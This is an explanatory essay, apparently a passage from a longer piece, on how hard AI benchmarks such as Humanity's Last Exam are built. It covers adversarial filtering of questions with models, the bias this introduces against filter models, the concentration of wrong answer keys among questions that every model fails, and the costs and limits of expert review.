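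Both conditions are doubtful. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes objections from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. Calculations predict that oganesson would be a solid, and some chemists argue that it is too reactive to be called noble. Published tables of the noble gases in terrestrial matter, including one from 2002, leave it out. Oganesson atoms also last less than a thousandth of a second, so at almost every moment of 2002 the Earth probably contained none. If an element with no atoms on Earth can be the rarest, oganesson was also the rarest in 2001, and the date in the question doesn't affect the answer.

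The official answer is defensible as the solution to a riddle, but it fails the organisers' requirement that other experts accept it. A model that answers "radon" may get all the relevant chemistry right and still lose the point because its answer doesn't match the author's unstated classification of the element. The author could fix the question by asking which group 18 element scientists first synthesised in 2002, but the answer would then be easy to look up.

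FutureHouse blames questions like this on the incentive to defeat models, and estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflict with published research. The incentive is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. The GPQA paper estimates that up to 26% of its full set may lack an objectively correct answer, even though its questions didn't have to defeat a model. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that difficult questions have many faults even before any model test. GPQA Diamond kept only questions that other experts could answer, whereas reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

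### Why the organisers chose this design

The organisers wanted a test that would still be informative after leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) also argued that easy tests can't separate systems that ace undergraduate exams from those that can contribute to research. The *Nature* article adds that researchers and policymakers need a common reference point for judging AI capabilities.

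Testing questions on models first also saved a lot of expert time. At GPQA's nominal rate of two 15-minute checks per question and $100 an hour, checking all 13,000 questions that passed would have cost $650,000, more than the entire prize pool. Checking only the 2,500 released questions would have cost $125,000. The actual cost would be higher, because many of these questions need more than 15 minutes and it is hard to find two specialists in each of over a hundred subjects. Still, the project spent half a million dollars on prizes, so it might have been able to afford independent answers to the final set.

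The article claims less than the call did about what the exam can measure. It says a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and knowledge at the forefront of science, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously or has reached artificial general intelligence, meaning broad ability at a human level. This limit is sensible, and it means the exam can't fully make the distinction Scale AI wanted. Every question has a short answer that its author already knows, while a researcher also has to choose the problem and judge whether an unexpected result is right.

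## Filtering questions with the models to be tested

Humanity's Last Exam used a failure screen, a rule that keeps an item only if chosen models get it wrong. This is also called adversarial filtering, and the chosen models are called filter models. Much of the evidence on how such screens behave comes from language models that are no longer considered strong. That evidence is still relevant because the main problem comes from choosing items by a model's mistakes, whichever model is used.

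### Replacing wrong answers that are too easy to spot

The name comes from Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, who built 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. A model reads a caption and the start of the next one, for example that a woman sits down at a piano and then "she", and picks one of four endings. The real caption supplies the right ending. People who invent wrong endings tend to leave clues in their style, so the builders had a language model write 1,023 candidates per question and chose among them in a loop:

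1. Split the questions at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a simple classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. On the second part, find the wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and swap up to two per question for candidates that it rates higher.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings and removed any that were gibberish. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

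BERT, a newer language model, soon passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when they hid the first caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. Guessing gives 25%. BERT had largely learned to recognise machine-written text, using clues that the simpler classifier had missed.

HellaSwag repeated SWAG's filtering loop with BERT as the filter model. With SWAG's text generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because none of the generated wrong endings were convincing enough. With a better generator, it fell below 30%. The finished dataset has 70,000 questions, on which people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. On the questions from video captions, people at first picked the real ending only 60% of the time. Workers raised this to 94% by replacing realistic-sounding wrong endings over several rounds.

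### Removing items that a simple classifier can predict

AFLite, first proposed in *WinoGrande* (2019), deletes whole items, so it needs no spare wrong answers. It also takes less compute, because the large model is trained only once. The builders train that model on a small part of the dataset, discard that part, and use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. They then train simple classifiers on random portions of these items to predict the labels of the rest.

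Each item's predictability score is the share of correct predictions from classifiers not trained on it. If 36 of 40 predictions are correct, the score is 0.9. AFLite removes a batch of the highest-scoring items above a set threshold, then repeats the process on the remaining items. It stops when too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

Filtering aims to remove items whose wording gives the answer away. SNLI, for example, consists of sentence pairs, and a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) that the model RoBERTa could label 72% of the pairs correctly from the second sentence alone. After filtering, this fell to 48.5%. RoBERTa's accuracy with both sentences fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and the smaller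 training set accounts for only about four points of that drop.

Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. As Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge, the method may also remove items that are simply easy.

### Writing against a live model

Question writers can also filter as they write. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave crowd workers a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and asked for a sentence that fitted the label but fooled a model. The worker saw the model's prediction at once and could try up to five times, or ten in later rounds. Two other people then had to agree with the label, and a third broke ties. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and made it the next target.

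Workers found the later models harder to fool. Between the first and second rounds, the share of attempts that produced a confirmed model error fell from 18% to 8%, and the average time per confirmed error rose from 3.3 to 5.9 minutes. The human check also became more important, because checkers confirmed only 49% of the apparent errors in the second round, compared with about 62% in the first.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into *Dynabench*, a public platform with four language tasks, where new rounds could target the best current models indefinitely. They put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1, compared with $0.50 for SNLI, and argued that the higher price could be a bargain if the benchmark lasted longer.

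More recent benchmark builders often filter questions with a panel of models. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, dropped questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly, and BigCodeBench-Hard kept programming tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved. Humanity's Last Exam accepted short-answer questions only if every model in its panel got them wrong.

### How little one failure shows

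Because models' answers vary from run to run, a filter that keeps the items a model fails will keep some that the model often solves. Suppose a model never solves 500 of the 1,000 items in a pool and solves the other 500 half the time, for an expected score of 25%. If the builder gives the model one attempt at each item and keeps the failures, about 750 items remain, including 250 that the model solves half the time. Its expected score on a retest is therefore 125 out of 750, or 16.7%. If the builder keeps only the items the model fails three times in a row, about 563 remain and the expected retest score is 5.6%.

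The last column of the table adds a second, equally strong model. It can also solve half of the items in the pool, each half the time, but which items it can solve is independent of which ones the first model can.

| Failures required | Items that survive | Filter model's retest score | Equally strong, unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 750 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 3 | 563 | 5.6% | 25% |
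| 6 | 508 | 0.8% | 25% |

Extra attempts make the set harder for the filter model but not for the unrelated one, so they widen a score gap that doesn't reflect a difference in ability. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap between them should be smaller than this.

Even three failures are fairly weak evidence about a single item. A model that solves an item 63% of the time will fail it three times in a row about once in twenty. Ten failures in a row are equally likely for a model that solves the item 26% of the time.

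o1 helped to filter Humanity's Last Exam and scored 8% on it, as one would expect if it could solve about one question in six half the time and never solved the rest. Phan and colleagues could have filtered more strongly, but chose to keep questions that models sometimes solve as a natural part of the dataset. Their warning about small changes near zero also fits the table. A new model can score several points higher than a filter model just because no questions were removed for the new model's own lucky answers.

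Current models are inconsistent even on easy material. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of close variants. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They succeeded at least once in four tries in every family, but all four times in only 85.8% of families on average. With only one attempt per prompt, these models would therefore have failed some questions that they can usually answer.

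### Is the filter model ranked too low?

The fairness objection to keeping only questions that a filter model fails is that this fits the benchmark to that model's particular weaknesses, so it ranks too low and models with different weaknesses rank too high. In an extreme example from Adversarial NLI, the BERT model used as the first round's target scored 0% on that round's test set because it had already failed every item. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%. On SNLI, which neither model had helped to select, their scores differed by only 1.3 points.

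Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They changed AFLite to filter only test items and applied it to four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. They ran all 18 models on every filtered set.

Stronger filter models generally produced sets that were harder for all the models tested. On MNLI, which resembles SNLI but covers more genres of text, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none exceeded 45%, and random guessing would score about a third. But the ranking changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places on the set filtered with its own base model, and none rose. The tested version of each model was trained separately from the version used for filtering, so the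 handicap wasn't limited to one trained copy's chance errors.

Some of the reshuffling was probably noise, since a few lucky answers can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But noise doesn't explain why the filter models so consistently moved down.

Phang's group also looked at how much people agreed on the surviving items. Five crowd workers had labelled each item in SNLI and MNLI, and the majority label became the answer key. The stronger the filter model, the less the workers had agreed on the surviving items. Agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite removed in its first pass. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contested items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggested filtering with several different models to reduce the unfairness, but expected agreement to stay low, as it had been with every filter model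 they tried.

Filtering questions with a model can unfairly lower that model's score without changing its rank. HellaSwag was filtered with BERT, but BERT-Large still came first, at 47.3%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT at 41.7%. A handicap changes the order of two models only if it is larger than the real gap between them, and BERT was well ahead of most of its competitors. The gaps between frontier models are much smaller, so a handicap could more easily change their order.

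### What the screen leaves out

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue more broadly that collecting questions current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Filtering can remove every question about a skill the filter model already has, even if the skill is essential to the task. If the filter model can add up minutes but makes mistakes with time zones, a filtered test about train journeys will consist mostly of questions about time zones. A later model could then get worse at adding minutes without scoring lower.

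Filtering this way also gives developers a bad incentive. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the filter model, or just by making different ones, because the filter has removed the questions that the new model would newly get wrong. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer might even train a model on different data for this purpose.

Their preferred remedy is an ordinary test set with careful labels and either harder questions or many more of them. They estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. At GPQA's cost of roughly $200 per question, 300,000 questions would cost $60 million. Builders of expert-level benchmarks therefore need harder questions, and to find them they will probably have to check questions against models at some point.

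Kiela and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They recommend using an ensemble of models with many different designs if a dataset depends too heavily on one target model. They would also combine adversarial questions with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources, and keep testing on old rounds to detect when models lose skills they once had. They call the objection that no ensemble can represent models that don't exist yet "a very valid criticism". They assume that a varied ensemble of good models is a reasonable approximation, but offer no guarantee. These proposals are sensible, but the paper has little evidence on how well they work.

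### A test with larger panels

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how much a larger panel helps. Under a majority rule, one model's result decides whether an item is kept only when the rest of the panel is evenly split. The item then stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model solves it. Taking part can therefore never raise a model's score on the answers the builder used for filtering, and the only open question is how much it lowers that score.

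Li estimated the loss to panel members from stored results by drawing panels at random. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had 8 models and 0.39 points when it had 96. On MMLU, using MMLU-Pro's rule, the loss was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64. Four points is more than the gap between first and seventeenth place in Vals AI's GPQA Diamond table.

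Panel members lose less when they are scored on answers that weren't used for filtering. When a panel of 8 models filtered BigCodeBench with one prompt format and Li scored the same models with another, they lost 1.24 points, about a third as much as on the answers used for filtering. Models related to panel members also lose a little. When one model family held four of the eight places instead of just one place, its members outside the panel lost another 0.66 points.

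Li found less evidence that filtering reverses rankings. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, five of its filter models scored 1.68 points lower on average than comparable models not used in the filter, though one of the five did better. Li found no firmly established reversal between any of these five and an unrelated model. When Li added models that other developers had built from the filter models, 36 reversals appeared. In all of them, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2, the family that supplied four of the eight filter models. Many of the other changes in order involved models that scored close to chance.

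The fairness objection is therefore correct, but with a varied panel the handicap is probably a few points at most. This estimate may not apply to frontier benchmarks, because the models in the MMLU analysis are several generations old, Li had only one stored run per model and prompt format, and the panels used majority rules. Humanity's Last Exam had only four filter models and a stricter rule, so the handicap there could be larger.

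### Choices for a builder

A larger panel reduces each member's handicap. On BigCodeBench the handicap was roughly inversely proportional to panel size, so going from 8 to 16 models would about halve it. On MMLU it shrank more slowly, partly because larger random panels contained more related models. This benefit applies to filtering by majority vote. If a question is kept only when every model fails it, adding models also makes the filter stricter, and the builder loses more good questions that just one model happened to solve.

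The filter models should come from different developers, and no model family should supply several of them. Phang's group recommends not measuring a set's difficulty with the models that filtered it. This is hard to follow for a frontier benchmark, because the strongest models are both the best filters and the ones people most want to compare. A builder could filter with last year's models and accept an easier set, or filter with current models and report those models' scores separately. I expect the second option to be better for most frontier benchmarks, since the filter models will soon have successors.

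The number of attempts depends on which items the builder wants to keep. An item that a model solves half the time is good for comparing models, so it is better to estimate how often a model solves each item than to remove every item that has ever been solved. If a model attempts each item eight times and the builder keeps those solved at most twice, the filter keeps about 96% of the items that the model solves one time in ten and 14% of those it solves half the time. Keeping items that the model fails on a single attempt retains 90% and 50% of these groups, and requiring eight failures retains 43% and almost none. Whatever the rule, the scores published at release should come from fresh runs, because scores from the filtering runs are biased downwards on the items kept.

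Including a random sample of unscreened questions helps with the coverage problem. Suppose 20% of a pool passes the screen, and on those questions model A, which was used for filtering, scores 10% while a new model B scores 18%. On the rejected questions, A scores 95% and B scores 90%. B leads by eight points on the published benchmark, but A leads on the whole pool, 78% to 75.6%. Finding this reversal requires testing some of the rejected questions.

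The sample doesn't have to be very large. With 400 rejected items, the five-point gap between A and B is about 2.7 standard errors. Having two experts check each item would cost $20,000 at GPQA's rate of $50 per question. Most of these items will be easy for frontier models, so the builder should report them separately so they don't dilute the main score.

Builders can also check whether filtering has biased their own sets. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Refusing these questions is the safe response, so the screen could favour its filter models. The benchmark's builders compared each family's scores with those of three models not used for filtering. Anyone can run a similar comparison on a failure screen if the builder publishes the filter models' names, the rule and the result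 for each item.

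## Why questions that every model fails have more wrong answers

Models are more likely to all fail a question when its answer key is wrong. Keeping only the questions that every model fails therefore raises the share with wrong keys, an effect called error enrichment. This happens even when the panel of models used for filtering is large and varied.

### The arithmetic of a failure screen

Take a pool of N items in which a share π is faulty (π is just a label here, not 3.14). The screen keeps a share c of the faulty items and a share f of all items. That leaves πcN faulty items among fN survivors, so the error rate among the survivors is

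θ = πc/f

The size of the pool cancels out. The error rate rises whenever c is larger than f, that is, whenever faulty items survive more often than the average item.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 items has 500 wrong keys. Models occasionally match a wrong key, for instance by making the same mistake as its author, so 485 of these items (97%) survive. If the models solve 85% of the 9,500 sound items, the other 1,425 also survive. The hard set then has 1,910 items, 25% of them with a wrong key. If a builder screens the same pool with better models that solve 97% of the sound items, only 770 items survive, and 63% of them have a wrong key.

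| Sound items that models solve | Sound survivors | Survivors with a wrong key | Error rate among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,550 | 485 | 5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 485 | 9% |
| 85% | 1,425 | 485 | 25% |
| 97% | 285 | 485 | 63% |
| 99% | 95 | 485 | 84% |

Every row has the same 485 questions with wrong answer keys. Screening with better models removes more of the correctly keyed questions but none of these, so wrong keys make up a larger share of the hard set as models improve. In the top row, the questions are so difficult that the screen removes almost nothing, and the remaining questions are about as reliable as the pool.

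Starting with fewer wrong answer keys helps, but less than one might hope. If the pool has 100 wrong keys instead of 500, and the models solve 97% of the correctly keyed questions, 25% of the questions that every model fails still have a wrong key.

About one in five questions submitted to Humanity's Last Exam got past the models, which is close to the third row. If 5% of all submitted questions had a wrong key, so did roughly a quarter of those that passed. Nobody measured the error rate of the submissions, and reviewers later discarded most of the questions that passed, so this estimate only indicates the possible scale. Running a stronger model on the finished exam works like a second screen. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 98 of the exam's physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. They blamed the question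 or its key for 86 and the model for only 8.

### A pool where the wrong labels are known

Measuring enrichment properly requires a pool in which people have checked every item, not just the ones that models fail. Few text benchmarks have such a pool, but ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, does. Each of its photographs is labelled with one of 1,000 classes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran hundreds of failure screens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two other groups had relabelled.

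For the newer relabelling, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts the original label as wrong if its class is not among the boxed objects, which makes 11.1% of the labels wrong. For the older relabelling, ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, and by this standard 15.7% of the original labels are wrong. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so the study reports its main results under both.

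The filters were 103 public image classifiers. Guo found the pattern using 66 of them, all trained on ImageNet's own labels, and kept 36 from two other families to test it. The screens varied in how many classifiers had to fail and how many crops of an image each had to get wrong.

A single ResNet-50, a widely used older network, failed on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers failed on 1,892 images, or 3.8%. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label according to ReImageNet and 69% according to ReaL.

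Most of the remaining images were also unsuitable for a harder benchmark. Another 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming a different object in the same photograph. For 71% of all the survivors, at least one classifier named something that was in the image. Only 11% of the survivors, about 200 images, were hard in the intended sense, because they showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised.

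The formula helps to explain how the error rate grew. Based on the published counts, the ResNet-50 screen kept about 59% of the wrongly labelled images and 19% of the correctly labelled ones. The screen with all 66 classifiers kept about 21% and 1.6%, respectively. It removed most of the wrongly labelled images, but it removed an even larger share of the correctly labelled ones, so errors made up more of what remained.

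Across 462 screens, Guo found that c is roughly proportional to f^0.53, where f is the share of survivors. Dividing by f makes the error rate, θ, roughly proportional to f^−0.47, so θ rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time f halves. If c stayed the same as screens got stricter, θ would double. The factor was 1.34 when screens were made stricter by requiring more classifiers to fail, and 1.49 when they required one classifier to fail on more crops.

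A strict failure screen therefore works much like software for finding label errors. One common method ranks images by how little probability the classifiers give to the official label. Guo took the lowest-probability images, matching the number that all 66 classifiers had got wrong, and found that 58% had a wrong label, compared with 61% for the screen. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong and colleagues use a related method, flagging questions whose pattern of right and wrong responses doesn't fit the models' overall scores. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions proved to be problematic. People use these tools to find items to remove, but a benchmark builder keeps the items that a failure screen selects.

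### How far the curve carries

Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels may share its labelling habits. One of the held-out families helps test this, because its 22 models learned from images paired with text and had no training on ImageNet's labels. The curve's predictions of the error rates for 213 screens built from these models were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The curve was equally accurate for 181 screens built from 14 models that had first trained on much larger image collections.

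Guo also applied the selection rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images and ran new screens on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected using ImageNet's original method.

| Failure screen | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on 324 crops | 47.3% | 53.6% |
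| ImageNet-A's rule: one model, limited to 200 classes, fails on ten crops | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2: all 66 classifiers fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The first three rows are tests of the rules, not of the released benchmarks, which contain other images and were cleaned by hand. For ImageNet-Hard, we also have direct evidence about the release, because half of its images come from ImageNet. For 32% of those images with a clear annotation, none of the labels the benchmark accepts is correct. Its builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated the remaining error rate at 14.7%.

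On ImageNet-V2, the curve was accurate for the mildest screen but far too low for the strictest. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Only 0.8% of its test labels are wrong, but about half of the images left after the strictest screens were mislabelled. The exact share is unreliable because the counts are small, 7 of 13 in one case. CIFAR-10 resembles the bottom rows of the 10,000-item table because its best classifier makes mistakes on only 0.8% of all test images, so a strict screen leaves almost no correctly labelled ones.

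The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. The factor of 1.4 is a good estimate for ImageNet's validation images. To get a usable estimate for a different pool, a benchmark builder would have to check a sample of the questions that every model fails.

### Screens that escaped

ImageNet-A missed the prediction by 36 points in the other direction, and most of the miss seems to come from its rule, which let the classifier choose among only 200 classes. With all 1,000 classes available, the same ten-crop rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Limiting the choice to 200 classes cut the survivors to 2.3%, but the share of wrong labels only fell to 24%. The classifier could no longer confuse an object with any of the 800 missing classes, so it matched more of the labels, which removed correctly and wrongly labelled images at about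 the same rate. In the formula, c and f both fell by roughly two-thirds, so θ hardly changed, and the screen looked much stricter without selecting more strongly for errors.

People then selected clear photographs of single objects for the released ImageNet-A, which probably removed many of the remaining errors. A volunteer labelled 200 of its images without seeing any model's output. Among the images the volunteer could decide on, 10% had a wrong label in the benchmark. That is about the same as the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, so the released benchmark has no measurable excess of wrong labels. The estimate is rough because the volunteer couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images. The error rate would be 7% if all 60 were labelled correctly and 37% if all were labelled wrongly.

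The other exception is AdVQA, a set of questions about photographs that people wrote to fool a model. Guo compared it with VQA v2, an ordinary set with ten human answers per question, and called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. A dispute suggests that the answer may be wrong but doesn't prove it. On VQA v2, 19.2% of all answers were disputed. Among the questions that six models all failed, the share was 66%, close to what the ImageNet curve predicts. AdVQA had a lower share of disputed answers than VQA v2, 10.5%, even though this pattern suggests that questions written to fool a model should have a higher one.

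Two or three other people had checked each question written for AdVQA, and it was kept only if at least two of them judged that it could be answered from the image. This checking may well explain the result, although Guo proposed the explanation only after seeing the result, and AdVQA also uses different photographs. Human checking can apparently remove the excess of wrong answers, but people checked ImageNet-Hard too, and many of its errors remained.

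### From photographs to text questions

Guo has announced a companion paper, still in preparation, on the answer keys of text benchmarks. For now, the formula indicates that the result will hold for these benchmarks only if the pool contains some faulty items, the models solve a good share of the sound ones, and nobody has removed the faulty items after the screen. Mathematics problems that no model can solve would show little enrichment, even if many of their keys were wrong.

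Models must also rarely match a wrong key. They seldom do when the answer is a number or a phrase, so c should stay close to 100% for such questions however many models have to fail. Enrichment could then be steeper than on ImageNet, where c fell to about 21%. For multiple-choice questions, c depends on the kind of error. If none of the four options is correct and four models guess independently, only 32% of the questions survive. If one option is correct but the key points to another, strong models will choose the correct one and the question will almost always survive. Contamination lowers c, because a model that has memorised a wrong key gets credit for it and the screen removes the question.

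In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) measured this directly on text. They tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve failed the same 107. They then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys. It found a fault in 65 of those 107 questions (61%), in 60 of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed (13%), and in none of 60 questions that every model had solved.

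The match with ImageNet's 61% is a coincidence, because most of the medical faults were milder. Only 18 of the 65 keys were plainly wrong. One was outdated, 22 questions had another defensible answer, and 24 were ambiguous. All 65 count as faulty here, but rewording the question could fix many of them. No doctor reviewed the verdicts, which is a serious weakness because an auditor that tended to give the same medical answers as the other models would also reject the keys they all missed and accept the keys they all matched, whether or not those keys were right.

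In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence from programming. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks for training models, in which hidden software tests decide whether a fix counts. A small model tried each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of the same type, and found such tests in most of the tasks that models often fail.

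Zhang and colleagues counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the bug report. AI models judged whether that fix was reasonable, but labels from human annotators in a separate project showed a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. The researchers also repaired tasks by adding requirements that the tests enforced but the bug report had left out. The model then solved the repaired tasks about two more times out of eight on average. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

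A question that nearly every model fails doesn't always have a wrong answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and checked every question that at most one model had solved. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam and none in the college and doctoral ones. The other questions it checked were hard, needed a picture, or referred to an earlier question that the model couldn't see. When an exam has almost no wrong keys, checking the questions that models fail can't turn up many.

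### Checking the survivors

Wrong answer keys are concentrated among the questions that models fail, which makes an unchecked hard set unreliable but also makes the errors cheaper to find. In the 10,000-question pool, one question in 20 has a wrong key. Among the 770 questions that the better models all fail, more than half do. At GPQA's rate of $50 per question for two expert checks, reviewing those 770 would cost $38,500, compared with $500,000 for the whole pool. If the experts caught every error, 285 sound, difficult questions would remain.

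Guo tried something similar with ImageNet, starting from 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 444 of them, about one in 13, passed a strict test, which required both relabelings to give the image its original label and no other. The verified images are still hard. The 36 held-out classifiers averaged 44% accuracy on them, compared with 22% on all 5,735 images and 79% on ImageNet as a whole.

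## Organising expert review that finds wrong answers

Paying two experts to check the 770 hardest questions in the 10,000-item pool produces a clean set only if they catch every wrong answer key. Reviewers miss some, and how many they miss depends largely on what they see before they form an opinion.

### Four ways to check an answer

The easiest check is to give a reviewer the question, the key and the author's solution, and ask whether the reasoning is sound. This finds missing steps, unstated assumptions and keys that contradict the solution. If the solution to the train question reads "20 minutes before midnight plus 75 after makes 95" and the key is 135, an attentive reviewer will notice the mismatch.

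If the solution to a question about a train journey contains "one hour and thirty-five minutes, so 135 minutes", the mistake is easier to miss because the reader is following someone else's steps. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people's judgements stay close to a value they have already seen. The reader is also likely to adopt the solution's interpretation of the question. After seeing a solution that subtracts one clock time from the other, they are unlikely to ask whether the train crosses into another time zone.

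A reviewer who solves the question without seeing the key or the solution has no such anchor. A wrong key goes unnoticed only if the reviewer makes the same mistake as the author, and an ambiguity is exposed whenever the two read the question differently. But many experts can't solve the question at all. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which eight human teams attempted FrontierMath-type problems. About 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. For the rest, a builder couldn't tell from the teams' failures whether the key was wrong or the problem was just hard.

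A stronger check has two experts solve the question separately. If either disagrees with the key, a third person compares the arguments, preferably after hearing from the question's author. GPQA's two validators came close to this arrangement. The comparison matters because a lone objector is often mistaken. Phan and colleagues report that in a later check of biology, chemistry and health questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 25% were disputed if one dissenting expert was enough to count. The figure was 18% after several reviewers and the author had given their views. In several cases, confirming the answer depended on something only one reviewer knew about, such as a decades-old paper. However, some of the dropped objections may have been right, since authors have a reason to defend their own questions.

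The fourth method is to search the literature for evidence against the key. It works well for claims of fact, and it led FutureHouse to doubt that oganesson was the rarest noble gas. It helps little with a new mathematics problem whose answer nobody has published. Humanity's Last Exam also deliberately included questions that contributors based on their own experiments, and the method is weak on these too. If a search finds nothing on such a question, the key may still be right or wrong.

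| Form of review | Catches well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the author's solution | Gaps in the argument, keys that contradict the solution | Plausible slips, other readings of the question |
| One blind solution | Wrong keys, some ambiguities | Errors in questions the reviewer can't solve |
| Two blind solutions with adjudication | Wrong keys, more ambiguities, one reviewer's own mistakes | Misconceptions common in the field |
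| Literature search | Outdated or contested facts | Errors in original problems and unpublished results |

### Time, money and the shortage of experts

Blind solving is much more expensive than reading. At GPQA's nominal rate of $100 an hour, a five-minute reading of a problem costs about $8 and a 15-minute attempt to solve it costs $25. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics multiple hours, and the hardest take multiple days. If five hours is typical, two blind solutions cost $1,000 per problem, or $350,000 for a set of 350.

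*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* reports that Epoch AI paid mathematicians about $300 to $1,000 for contributing problems. If that was the price of one problem, checking it properly could easily cost more than buying it. A builder with a fixed budget then has to choose between checking a large set lightly and checking a much smaller one thoroughly, and the large set looks better in an announcement.

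Money doesn't entirely solve the problem, because few people are qualified to check a specialised question. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) quotes Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who looked at some of the research-level problems and said that none was really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. A benchmark builder who needs two more specialists in the same narrow topic may end up asking collaborators of the question's author, who learned the subject from the same papers.

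Careful reading is slow too. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, graders met at Harvard for two days of intensive review of proofs by AI models, although reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Even after this review, some of the proofs were borderline.

### The two review rounds of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam had about 13,000 questions to review after the models had failed them, and it relied mostly on reviewers reading them. In the first round, reviewers with a graduate degree in the field chose submissions to review, scored them from 0 to 5 and wrote feedback to help the author improve the question. Each question received one to three reviews. The instructions estimated three to five minutes per review, so even a question with three reviews got at most about 15 minutes of review, as much time as one GPQA validator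 spent.

For the second round, the organisers chose reviewers whose first-round feedback had been especially thorough. These reviewers graded the questions again, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the organisers approved the final selection.

The reviewers' instructions were even looser than the five-minute limit on verifying solutions. Reviewers were to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question". They were told "that is okay" if they lacked the knowledge to judge or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. If the question asked for the length of a train journey in minutes, 135 would pass this check as easily as 95, since both are plausible.

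The scoring scales also draw reviewers' attention away from whether the answer is correct. The first-round scores rank questions by difficulty, the level of knowledge they need and how much revision they require. A reviewer who doubted the answer could choose "Unsure", but the scale doesn't reward checking it. None of the seven second-round grades mentions a wrong answer. A question could therefore earn top marks in both rounds without anyone having solved it.

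The rounds were better suited to catching ambiguity. Reviewers had to reject open-ended and subjective questions, ask authors to explain unusual jargon, and make sure legal questions specified a date. These rules probably removed many bad questions, and a reviewer can apply most of them in five minutes.

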